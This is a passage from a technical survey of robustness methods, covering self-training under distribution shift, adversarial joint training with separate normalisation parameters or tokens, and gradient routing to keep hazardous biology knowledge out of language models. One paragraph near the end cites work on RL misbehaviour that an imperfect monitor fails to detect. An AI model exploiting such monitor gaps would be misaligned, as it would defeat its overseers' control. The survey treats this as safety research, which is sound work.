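If inputs move by half the margin, the factor is 4. With perfectly separable classes and unlimited inputs, the bound allows a loss of 0.1% to grow to 0.4% after one stage, 1.6% after two and 6.4% after three. Kumar and colleagues show that exponential growth can happen, with an example in which the loss roughly doubles every two stages. Direct adaptation can be worse still. In another of their examples, a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every input wrong two stages later, and self-training on those inputs doesn't help.

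Gradual self-training also needs regularisation, which restricts how far the model can fit its training labels. A teacher already fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly, so an unregularised student can copy it and learn nothing. Without regularisation, accuracy fell from 84% to 77% on Portraits and from 88% to 46% on gradually rotated handwritten digits. More unlabelled inputs did not narrow the gap. Training on the teacher's chosen class rather than its exact probabilities also matters, because a student can minimise its loss on the probabilities by reproducing them.

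The steps have to be small for each input, not just for the pool as a whole. Kumar and colleagues also built a sequence by mixing more and more target images into the source images. The mixture changed slowly, but each target image added was already fully shifted, and gradual self-training did not help.

### Spurious features

Self-training can sometimes cope with a large shift in one step, for example when a classifier relies on a spurious feature, which is correlated with the label in the source domain but unrelated to it in the target domain. If every labelled "3" is red and every labelled "8" is green, a classifier will learn to use colour, which is useless on digits of random colour. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that self-training on target data can remove this reliance, even though the loss does not directly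 penalise it.

They study a linear classifier whose score *t* is the sum of a signal part and a spurious part. The sign of *t* gives the predicted class, and |*t*| gives the confidence. Self-training lowers the average of exp(−|*t*|), an approximation to entropy that is small when the model is confident.

If an input's signal part is 3 and colour adds or subtracts 1 at random, the average loss is (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²)/2 = 0.077, compared with e⁻³ = 0.050 without colour. This input therefore pushes the weight on colour down. If the signal part is 0, the score is +1 or −1 and the loss is e⁻¹ = 0.37, compared with 1 without colour. This input pushes the weight on colour up, and the model becomes more confident in pure guesses.

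The proof that self-training helps assumes a teacher that is reasonably accurate on the target and does not rely too much on the spurious feature. It also assumes that the signal forms well-separated clusters without abrupt edges. Self-training can fail even when the teacher's average accuracy is good, because inputs with a very large signal part have a loss close to zero and barely influence training. If all the other inputs lie near the boundary, the result depends on this uncertain minority, and self-training amplifies the teacher's mistake.

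A better starting classifier should therefore make self-training more useful, and Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, found that it does. Across eight benchmarks, training on source labels alone gave an average target accuracy of 48.9%, and self-training raised it to 57.0%. They also tested contrastive pre-training, in which a network learns from unlabelled images to represent two altered versions of the same image similarly and different images differently. With contrastive pre-training, average accuracy was 62.4% without self-training and 67.6% with it. On satellite images, self-training added only 0.3 points without contrastive pre-training, but 3.5 points after it.

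### Why experiments disagree

In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) take a trained model and train it further for a few rounds on unlabelled shifted images, without the original training data. In most experiments they update only the scales and offsets in the normalisation layers. They report gains for nearly every kind of model they tried.

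Their pseudo-labelling method replaces cross-entropy with (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the pseudo-label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, whereas this loss never exceeds 1/*q*, which limits the damage from wrong labels.

The table gives error rates in per cent. The ImageNet-C rates are relative to those of AlexNet, an early network.

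| Model | Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 76.7 | 50.5 |
| ResNeXt-101, pre-trained on 3.5 billion images | ImageNet-C | 51.7 | 40.9 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet-C | 28.3 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and similar) | 63.8 | 54.1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet-R | 23.5 | 17.4 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Infographics | 77.9 | 94.3 |

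The last row is an exception, but it fits the theory. The model was initially wrong on more than three quarters of the infographics, so most of its pseudo-labels were wrong.

The gains came with drawbacks. After adaptation to the most severe corruptions, ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 74.2% to 69.8% on average, even with the normalisation statistics reset for clean images. Its confidence also became less trustworthy, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 2.3 to 10.6 points. Training for too many rounds made the models collapse.

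Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, came to a much less favourable conclusion. WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, and they added unlabelled data to eight of them. Most methods did no better than training on the labelled source data alone. Three of the image datasets show the pattern:

| Training method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam |
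|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled source images only | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Pseudo-labels, updated at every step | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| Contrastive pre-training | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| True labels for the added images | not available | 58.7 | 44.0 |

The Camelyon17 task is to detect tumours in tissue from a new hospital, scored by accuracy. The FMoW task is to classify land use in later satellite images, scored by accuracy in the worst region. The iWildCam task is to identify animal species at new camera sites, with a score averaged over species. On Camelyon17, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy at the new hospital by 14 points but raised it slightly at the original hospitals, from 90.6% to 91.3%, so someone with labels from only the original hospitals would have seen an improvement. Results at the new hospital varied between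 runs, with a standard deviation of 7 to 8 points for both methods.

Faulty implementations are an unlikely explanation, because almost all of the same methods beat ordinary training on a standard photograph-to-sketch test. The experiments differ in several other ways.

Rusak and colleagues adapted a separate copy of the model to each corruption and severity, so all the images used to adapt a given copy had the same alteration. Much of the damage from a corruption comes through the normalisation statistics. Re-measuring the mean and variance on corrupted images, without any pseudo-labels, lowered ResNet-50's error score from 76.7 to 62.2, more than half the total gain. It did nothing for the ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on 3.5 billion images, so that model's gain came from self-training. On the WILDS benchmark, their method worked on Camelyon17, where the target is one hospital, but not on FMoW,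 which mixes several domains.

The methods also differ in when they start pseudo-labelling. FixMatch assigns pseudo-labels from the beginning of training, when the model is still inaccurate. Noisy Student first trains a teacher fully, uses it to label the pool, trains a student on heavily altered images, and repeats this a few times. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that constantly updating pseudo-labels may do harm, but Rusak and colleagues got their best results by updating the teacher after every step, on models that were already fully trained. Together, these findings suggest that the quality of the first pseudo-labels matters more than how often they change.

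FixMatch's accuracy on Camelyon17 falls below the baseline's partly because the baseline was strong. In the WILDS experiments, the baseline model used no unlabelled images but learned from heavily altered labelled ones, including some with colour changes that imitate different tissue stains. These alterations alone raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. Compared with the 70.8% baseline, FixMatch's 71.0% would have suggested that training on unlabelled images did no harm.

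*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, by Oliver, Odena and colleagues, makes the same point for unlabelled inputs that have not shifted. An earlier study had reported that a consistency method cut the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 34.9% to 12.4%. When Oliver and colleagues tuned the labels-only model as carefully as the semi-supervised one, the same method cut the error only from 20.3% to 16.4%. Their best semi-supervised result was 13.1%. Fine-tuning a model pretrained on labelled ImageNet images gave an error of 12.1% without any unlabelled images.

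Methods that depend on altering inputs are also more limited outside photographs. For example, there are few established ways to alter a molecule without changing its properties. On the WILDS molecule data, pseudo-labels lowered the score from 28.3 to 19.7. On the two text datasets, self-training made little difference.

### Pools with irrelevant images

A sketch of a horse has a correct label even if the teacher misses it, but an image from a class outside the task has none. Oliver and colleagues found that adding such images can make a model worse than training on the labelled data alone. They used six animal classes with 400 labels each and an unlabelled pool of four classes, and increased the number of those four that were outside the task. They did not retune the methods for each pool, which may exaggerate the harm. In a similar test in *RealMix* (2019), MixMatch and Mean Teacher, another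 consistency method, beat the baseline when the mismatch was small but did much worse than the baseline when three or all four of the unlabelled classes were irrelevant.

An obvious remedy is to remove such images before training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *USE*, published a filter of this kind in March 2026:

1. Train a model on the labelled images only.
2. Compute the entropy of its prediction for each unlabelled image. Entropy is zero for a certain prediction and ln *k* for an even spread over *k* classes.
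3. Estimate how densely the images lie along this scale, and compare the result with a flat density of 1/ln *k*.
4. Find the lowest entropy at which the estimated density falls below the flat one, and discard every image above it.

They tested the filter on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels and 50,000 relevant unlabelled images. They then added either Tiny ImageNet images, which resemble the relevant ones, or SVHN house numbers, which do not. The added images made up between 0% and 80% of the pool, and the table shows accuracy averaged over these levels. Training on the labelled images alone gave 64.7%.

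| Method | Tiny ImageNet, unfiltered | Tiny ImageNet, filtered | SVHN, unfiltered | SVHN, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 61.8% | 71.5% | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| MixMatch | 62.6% | 66.1% | 54.3% | 66.0% |
| FixMatch | 65.7% | 67.0% | 67.8% | 66.9% |
| FlexMatch | 70.1% | 70.4% | 69.8% | 69.6% |
| UDA | 69.2% | 69.7% | 71.6% | 70.3% |

The filter helped virtual adversarial training (VAT) and MixMatch most. VAT penalises changes in the prediction under small adversarial perturbations, and neither method ignores uncertain images by itself. The other three methods already have a confidence threshold, so they gained little or lost slightly. With 1,000 labels, the first model is better, and every method improved on average. FixMatch, for example, rose from 82.7% to 84.5% with Tiny ImageNet. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, all changes were below one point.

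Even with an uncontaminated pool, the filter raised VAT from 69.8% to 73.2% and MixMatch from 63.4% to 66.2%, so only part of its benefit comes from removing irrelevant images. But relevant images that are badly shifted can also have high entropy, so the filter may discard images the model needs to adapt to the shift.

The C-Score experiments from August 2026, described earlier, ask whether clean accuracy reveals the damage. In about 620 training runs, Chen, Fu and colleagues combined four methods with six sources of irrelevant images. Besides accuracy and the concentration of predictions in a few classes, they tracked three other signs of trouble:

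- the average entropy of predictions on the pool
- the distance between the model's average outputs for labelled and pseudo-labelled images of the same class
- the agreement between the parameter changes that the supervised and unsupervised losses call for

Concentration distinguished the levels of contamination most clearly. The agreement between parameter changes stayed near zero and was of little use.

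A simple calculation supports the earlier doubt about FixMatch's score of 0.55 with house numbers. Suppose a model puts all the house numbers, which are half the pool, in one class and spreads everything else evenly across all the classes. That class then receives 55% of the predictions, yet the model scores 0.63 on the index, higher than FixMatch's 0.55. The same pool clearly harmed FlexMatch, whose clean accuracy fell by almost ten points to 69.4%.

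Keeping irrelevant images below the confidence threshold did not always protect accuracy either. At the highest contamination, CIFAR-100 images passed FixMatch's threshold at about 2% of the rate for relevant images, and house numbers at about 3%, yet the CIFAR-100 images reduced accuracy far more. Accuracy was sometimes higher with light contamination than with a clean pool (76.5% with 20% pure noise, for example, against 71.3%). These gains may be due to chance, because results varied by four or five points between runs and all the comparisons use the same clean baseline.

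### A few labels from the target domain

Unlabelled inputs show how the inputs are distributed but not what the right answers are, so even a few labelled target samples add information. *When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) studies how many labels a trainer needs. In its linear models, the label helps produce the input, as a disease produces the features of a scan, and the shift changes only a limited part of that process.

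When the shift has few dimensions, the source data and the unlabelled target data can determine everything the two domains share, which leaves only a small correction to learn from labels. The number of target labels needed grows with the dimension of the shift, which might be five, rather than that of the input, which might be 1,000. Ha and Chen prove that no method can do substantially better for the three kinds of shift they study. The result depends on the shift being this simple, and it covers linear prediction with squared error, not deep image classifiers.

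A trainer usually doesn't know which kind of shift has occurred. Ha and Chen suggest adapting several models under different assumptions, fine-tuning each on some of the target labels, and using the remaining labels to choose the best. The number of extra labels needed to choose grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

Target labels can also show that adaptation has failed. Oliver and colleagues use a standard inequality to calculate that estimating accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 labelled samples. By the same formula, 100 samples give an estimate within about 14 points and 1,000 within about four. A few hundred labels could therefore expose a failure like that of EfficientNet-L2 on infographics, but could not reliably distinguish two methods whose accuracies differ by a point or two.

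## Shared and separate parameters for clean and manipulated inputs

In the methods described so far, clean and manipulated inputs mostly pass through the same parameters. A trainer can instead give each kind some parameters of its own, and must then decide how much of the network the two should share. Most experiments on this use labelled images that the trainer perturbs, so the original image and its correct label are always available.

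### Joint training

Joint training on clean and adversarial images minimises

*α* · *L*(*x*, *y*) + (1 − *α*) · max *L*(*x*′, *y*)

where *x* is a clean image with label *y*, *L* is the cross-entropy, and the maximum is over all permitted perturbed copies *x*′. Setting *α* to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 gives training on adversarial images alone.

A network that uses the same parameters for clean and manipulated inputs can lose accuracy on clean ones. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained four sizes of ResNet, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on clean images, with their method, AdvProp, in the last row.

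| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Joint, everything shared | 73.5% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| AdvProp | 77.1% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 80.1% |

Sharing all parameters between clean and manipulated inputs can make a model less robust. *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) trained a fully shared vision transformer jointly on clean and adversarial ImageNet images. Its clean accuracy was 82.4%, almost the same as with ordinary training, but its robust accuracy at 4/255 was zero, even though half of its training loss came from adversarial images.

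An early explanation concerned the normalisation layers. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two different distributions, and reported that they produce clearly different means and variances inside the network. Suppose an internal value averages 1 on clean images and 3 on perturbed ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. A batch split equally between the two has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. The layer then rescales a typical clean value to (1 − 2)/√2 = −0.71, whereas statistics from clean images alone would give 0. The averages stored for use after training also describe the mixture, so they do not fit clean test images.

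### AdvProp

AdvProp, short for adversarial propagation, gives the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for adversarial ones. All other layers are common to both. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean labelled images.
2. Attack the network with the auxiliary set in place, which produces a perturbed copy of each image.
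3. Run the clean images through the network with the main set and compute their loss.
4. Run the perturbed copies through it with the auxiliary set and compute their loss, using the same labels.
5. Add the two losses and update the parameters.

The shared layers learn from both batches, while each normalisation set learns only from its own. After training, the trainer discards the auxiliary set and uses the main one for every test image. For EfficientNet-B7, the largest network in the main experiments, the auxiliary set adds only 0.5% to the number of parameters during training. The attack adds much more overhead, because with the default five attack steps, each training step needs roughly seven forward and backward passes instead of one.

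On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%. The network's error score on ImageNet-C's corruptions, which it had not trained on, fell from 59.4 to 52.9. Smaller networks gained less clean accuracy, at most 0.4 points for those below EfficientNet-B4. They also did better when trained with weaker attacks. EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.6% clean accuracy when the perturbations changed each colour value by at most one step out of 255, and 77.1% with a limit of four steps.

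How much the separate layers contribute depends on the network. Compared with fully shared joint training, AdvProp added 0.9 points of clean accuracy on EfficientNet-B0 but only 0.1 on B7. The fully shared B7 reached 85.1%, which also beat ordinary training. On ImageNet-C, separate layers still lowered B7's error score from 56.0 to 52.9. Xie and colleagues suggest that large networks can represent both kinds of image in similar ways, and that earlier studies found only harm because they used weaker networks and perturbations four times as large. But even their largest ResNet lost accuracy under fully shared training, so size alone does not explain the difference.

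AdvProp improves accuracy on clean and corrupted images, but these gains do not imply resistance to adversarial attacks. When Rebuffi and colleagues attacked similar jointly trained models using the parameters for clean images, robust accuracy was at most 0.02%.

### Statistics or trained parameters

AdvProp's auxiliary layers duplicate the measured mean and variance as well as the learned scale and offset. To find out which pair matters, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a shared mean and variance but separate scales and offsets. Its robust accuracy matched that of the full AdvProp design, which was above 34% at 4/255. When the scales and offsets were shared too, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training.

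They also tried layer normalisation and group normalisation, which compute the mean and variance for each image separately, so mixing clean and adversarial images in a batch cannot distort these statistics. If distorted statistics were the cause, a fully shared network should have kept its robustness. The network still lost robustness, and separate scales and offsets again solved the problem. This is stronger evidence than the ResNet-50 comparison, because the shared-statistics version there also rescaled perturbed images with accumulated averages instead of those of the current batch.

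*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* had reported that group normalisation worked as well as two sets of batch normalisation layers. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the type of attack. The earlier tests used targeted attacks, which try to make the model give one particular wrong answer. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so it is harder to resist, and it exposed a weakness the earlier tests had missed.

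*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) confirms that two sets of scales and offsets perform about as well as two complete sets of normalisation layers. It proposes that clean and adversarial images give the network two different tasks, and that this matters more than the difference between their distributions. *SOLAR* (2025) applies a similar idea to networks that contain smaller networks for use on weaker devices. Giving each smaller network its own output layer improved both accuracy and robustness, because the smaller networks no longer interfered with each other through a shared one.

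### Two tokens in a vision transformer

If separate trained parameters are what matters, very few of them may be enough. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a classification token, which starts with the same learned values for every image. The transformer's layers then pass information between all the tokens. Rebuffi and colleagues trained two classification tokens, one for clean images and one for adversarial ones, and shared all other parameters. Their transformer computes its answer from the patch tokens alone, so the classification token can affect the answer only by changing how the layers process the patches.

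The second token adds 768 parameters to a network of 86 million. The network runs in clean mode with the clean token and in robust mode with the adversarial token. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, with robust accuracy measured under a 40-step gradient attack at 4/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial images only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
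| Joint, everything shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Joint, two tokens, clean mode | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Joint, two tokens, robust mode | 77.69% | 49.87% |
| Joint, separate scales and offsets, clean mode | 83.63% | 0% |
| Joint, separate scales and offsets, robust mode | 77.65% | 50.02% |

Separate scales and offsets add about 38,000 parameters and give practically the same results as the second token. Clean mode is about a point more accurate than an ordinary model, but robust mode is about six points less robust than a model trained only on adversarial images. Giving adversarial images more weight (*α* = 0.4) narrowed the robustness gap and raised clean accuracy to 83.76%. With this weighting, robust accuracy under a stronger combination of attacks that included AutoAttack was 49.6%, compared with 54.2% for adversarial training alone.

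The strength of the training attack also matters. These models were trained against a two-step attack. With one-step attacks, robust mode had no robustness and clean-mode accuracy fell to about 81%, lower than with ordinary training. Rebuffi and colleagues think the network had learned to withstand the weak attack, so it no longer learned anything useful from the perturbed images. They saw the same collapse in the fully shared transformer, but they have no theory of why 768 extra parameters prevent it.

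Clean accuracy also improved on smaller datasets, as long as the perturbations were not too large. On CIFAR-10, joint training at 2/255 raised the clean accuracy of a smaller transformer from 94.6% to 97.1%. On SVHN, accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.4% at 1/255 but fell to 96.2% at 8/255.

### Choosing or mixing the modes

No single mode has both the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy, so someone has to choose a mode for each image. Accuracy falls by about 6 points if a clean image is run in robust mode, and by about 50 points if an adversarial image is run in clean mode.

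If the user cannot tell the images apart and has to choose one mode for all of them, the better choice depends on how many are adversarial. Let that share be *p*. Clean mode is right on about 83.6% of clean images and almost no adversarial ones, and robust mode on 77.7% and 49.9%. Robust mode has the higher overall accuracy when

49.9*p* > 5.9(1 − *p*)

or when *p* is above roughly 11%. This assumes attacks at 4/255 and counts all errors equally. If errors on adversarial images are more costly, robust mode is worth using at a lower share.

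Rebuffi and colleagues also tried a compromise, a weighted average of the two tokens:

token = *β* · clean token + (1 − *β*) · adversarial token

As *β* rises from 0 to 1, the network moves smoothly from robust mode to clean mode. In the model trained with *α* = 0.4, clean accuracy was 78.3% at *β* = 0, 81.5% at 0.5 and 83.8% at 1. The same averaging fails for two networks trained separately, one on clean images and one on adversarial images. An equal average of their parameters had a clean accuracy of 0.14%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Averaging probably works for the tokens because all the other parameters are shared, but Rebuffi and colleagues could not prove this.

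With an average token, the user does not have to choose a mode for every image, but the trade-off remains. The average token also adds little under other kinds of shift. Over eight test sets, including ImageNet itself, sketches and corruptions, the best value of *β* gave a mean accuracy of 61.23%, compared with 61.18% in clean mode and 55.84% for an ordinary model. Nearly all of the gain over the ordinary model came from joint training. Averaging the predictions from both modes gave a better trade-off than averaging the tokens, but it takes twice the computation.

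### Adjusting for the strength of an attack

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, replace the two modes with a continuous setting. Their network receives the perturbation size *ε* along with the image. A small additional network turns *ε* into a scale and an offset for each channel, a group of internal values that respond to the same pattern across the image:

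adjusted value = (1 + *Γ*(*ε*)) · value + *B*(*ε*)

During training, *ε* is drawn from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with 0 chosen more often than the others. The image is perturbed by up to *ε*, and the network is given the matching setting. The additional parts increase the number of parameters by 4.6%.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, under a 20-step gradient attack.

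| Model | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images only | 95.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained at 2/255 | 91.1% | 79.3% | 28.7% |
| Trained at 8/255 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 43.1% |
| Trained at mixed strengths, no setting | 87.6% | 78.6% | 39.2% |
| Adjustable, correct setting | 93.9% | 80.5% | 45.2% |
| Adjustable, always set to 8/255 | 87.4% | 79.6% | 45.2% |
| Adjustable, always set to 0 | 93.9% | 74.5% | 11.7% |

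With the correct setting, one network did about as well as a separate model for each strength. An attacker will not reveal the attack's strength, so the row for a constant setting of 8/255 is more realistic. With that setting, the network still beat the model trained only at 8/255, by 3 points on clean images and 2 points at full strength, but its clean accuracy was more than 6 points lower than with the correct setting. Hou and Liu leave estimating the strength from the image to future work.

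The results were worse on Tiny ImageNet. With a larger network, the adjustable model's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for a model trained at that strength. With the ResNet-18, its clean accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 60.4% for an ordinary model. These results do not support Hou and Liu's general claim that one adjustable model matches or beats a set of specialised ones.

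*DIGN* (2026) compares joint training with training only small modules that adapt a frozen robust network to random noise in its input. Training everything from scratch gave 84.2% clean accuracy and 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while training only the modules gave 83.0% and 70.0%. Without added noise at test time, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 37.4%, so much of the robustness depends on that noise. Random noise also makes attacks harder, so the 70.0% figure depends heavily on how well the attack accounts for it.

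### Unwanted documents and removable parameters

Separate parameters can also keep part of the training data from influencing the final model. For example, a developer may want a language model to learn general science but not the biology that could help someone make a weapon. These documents are unwanted, but they have not been altered. An encyclopedia article about viruses, for instance, has no clean original. This case resembles the methods above because two groups of samples update different parameters and the developer can mark only some of the unwanted documents.

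AdvProp discards its auxiliary layers after training, but the shared layers keep what they learned from adversarial images. Here the developer wants the opposite, so updates from unwanted documents have to stay out of the shared parameters. The general approach is called gradient routing. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of every layer for unwanted knowledge and treats three groups of documents differently:

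| Documents | Parameters in use | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as unwanted | All | Reserved ones only |
| Marked as wanted | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unmarked | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The rest of the network is prepared for this because it has already trained on wanted documents without those parameters.

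Unmarked documents can change every parameter, but Shilov and colleagues argue that training on an unmarked biology article spreads biology knowledge across the network much less than expected. The marked articles have already made the reserved parameters good at predicting biology text. When an unmarked article arrives, these parameters are active and respond strongly to it, so they receive most of the update. This makes them still better at predicting biology text and leaves less for the other parameters to learn. Researchers call this effect absorption.

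To test it, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They then measured how strongly each text would change the parameters without masking. Spanish text mainly changed the reserved parameters, and English text mainly changed the others. The evidence is weaker for the unreserved parameters, where Spanish caused only slightly smaller changes than English. The size of a change also does not show what the model learns from it.

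A second, more direct measurement estimates how much of the unmarked text leaked into the remaining parameters. With a fifth of the Spanish text unmarked, the model was trained on 144 million unmarked Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words). After the reserved parameters were removed, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so by this measure less than 1% of the unmarked text had leaked. The share stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unmarked. It was lower in larger models, although the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters.

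### Comparison with filtering

The simplest alternative is to delete the marked documents before training. The whole network then trains on any unwanted document that the filter misses. A stricter filter misses fewer of these documents but also deletes more useful text.

Shilov and colleagues compared the methods on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. A weak filter removed the biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. Both filtered models trained for as long as the others, so they trained longer on the remaining articles. For each method, the table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally well. Higher figures are better for biology, and lower figures are better for everything else.

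| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

Masking removed the most biology, leaving the equivalent of 1% of ordinary training, compared with 4% or 5% for the filters. It preserved more of the related subjects than the strict filter but much less than the weak one. On general knowledge, masking did worse than an ordinary model and both filters did better. Filtering therefore sacrifices less when the marks are reliable and the developer does not need the related subjects.

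Knowledge that is suppressed rather than removed tends to return quickly with further training. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This took 350 steps after either masking or strict filtering and 325 after weak filtering, but only 50 after a method that tries to erase the knowledge from an already trained model. Masking therefore removed biology about as thoroughly as filtering.

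A developer might also want to keep the reserved parameters in a version for trusted users. With full masking, that version learned biology only as well as an ordinary model would with 15% of the computation. Looser masking improved its biology learning and still allowed strong removal.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on much larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, by removing text related to biological threats before training. A keyword list flagged documents, and some versions used a classifier to choose which of these to delete. The strictest version deleted them all, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation and caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed subject, but they could still use such information when it was in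 the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect the same weakness in models trained with masking.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. The method adds a small removable module for each subject to every layer. Documents on a subject always update its module but only sometimes update the shared parameters. When every document was marked, removing modules gave results close to filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Producing five combinations of subjects took one training run, compared with five for filtering.

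When only half the data was marked, the modular model learned less about the unwanted subjects than filtered models did. It predicted them as well as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for the filtered models. It still learned much of the unwanted material, far more than the leakage figures for Spanish stories would suggest, but the two experiments differ in their data and measures, and Roland and colleagues also let marked documents update the shared parameters part of the time. They think absorption probably explains the advantage over filtering but have not tested this directly. They also do not know whether the separation survives later training on instructions or human feedback.

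In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used removable parameters for unwanted behaviour that an imperfect monitor flags during training. In their main experiment, removing these parameters also left no increase in the kinds of misbehaviour the monitor could not detect.

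## Freezing parameters between training stages

The joint methods above train on clean and manipulated inputs together. A trainer can instead train on one kind and then fine-tune on the other. The fine-tuning loss covers only the second kind, so fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned from the first. Freezing some parameters protects them but leaves the model less room to adapt. A frozen layer's output can still change if the trainer updates an earlier layer, because the update changes the frozen layer's input.

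### Clean and adversarial stages

In a preliminary experiment for AdvProp, Xie and colleagues trained networks on adversarial ImageNet images for 175 epochs (passes through the training set), then on clean images for the rest of training. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized network, reached 78.2% clean accuracy with adversarial images alone and 81.5% with the clean stage added, 0.2 points below ordinary training. The larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8% with both stages, 0.3 points above ordinary training but below the 85.1% from joint training with every parameter shared. They suggest that the clean stage partly overrides what the network learned from adversarial images. They compared only clean accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how much robustness the networks kept.

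The opposite order is common because most public pretrained models have learned from clean images only. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that adversarial fine-tuning at full strength can stop such a model from learning its new task at all. At a perturbation strength of 4/255, accuracy at recognising aircraft types stayed below 5% for more than 30 of the 50 epochs.

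Their remedy is to raise the perturbation size gradually. It is zero for the first 12 epochs, grows in equal steps until epoch 37, and then stays at full strength. The table compares this schedule with a fixed perturbation size of 4/255. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack of the same size.

| Pretrained model and task | Fixed: clean | Fixed: robust | Gradual: clean | Gradual: robust |
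|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer, aircraft | 7.7% | 4.8% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| Swin transformer, everyday objects | 80.0% | 57.2% | 85.4% | 56.4% |
| ConvNeXt, aircraft | 7.6% | 4.5% | 78.4% | 38.0% |
| ConvNeXt that was already robust, aircraft | 78.3% | 62.0% | 80.2% | 49.7% |

The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of six non-robust models and five datasets. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose in 21 of them and fell in nine. The gradual increase matters as much as the clean start. When Ngnawé and colleagues went straight from clean images to full strength, accuracy fell back to its starting level and did not recover unless the clean stage was very short.

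The ConvNeXt that was already robust lost 12 points of robust accuracy when the schedule started without perturbations, and the later epochs at full strength did not restore them. A clean stage therefore helps a model that is not yet robust, but it can remove robustness built in an earlier stage.

### Training the last layer first

A trainer who reuses a pretrained network for a new task usually replaces its last layer with a new, randomly initialised one. The trainer can then train the whole network, or train only the new layer and freeze the rest. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared these two options with a third, training the new layer first and then the whole network. They trained on six labelled datasets and tested on new images from the same source and on ten shifted test sets.

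| Parameters trained | Same distribution | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Updating the whole network improved accuracy on familiar inputs but reduced it on shifted ones. To see why, suppose a two-layer linear network takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, as input, and the correct answer is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. Pretraining has produced the feature *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, with *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1. The new last layer multiplies this feature by *v*, which starts at zero. In all the labelled inputs, *x*₂ is zero.

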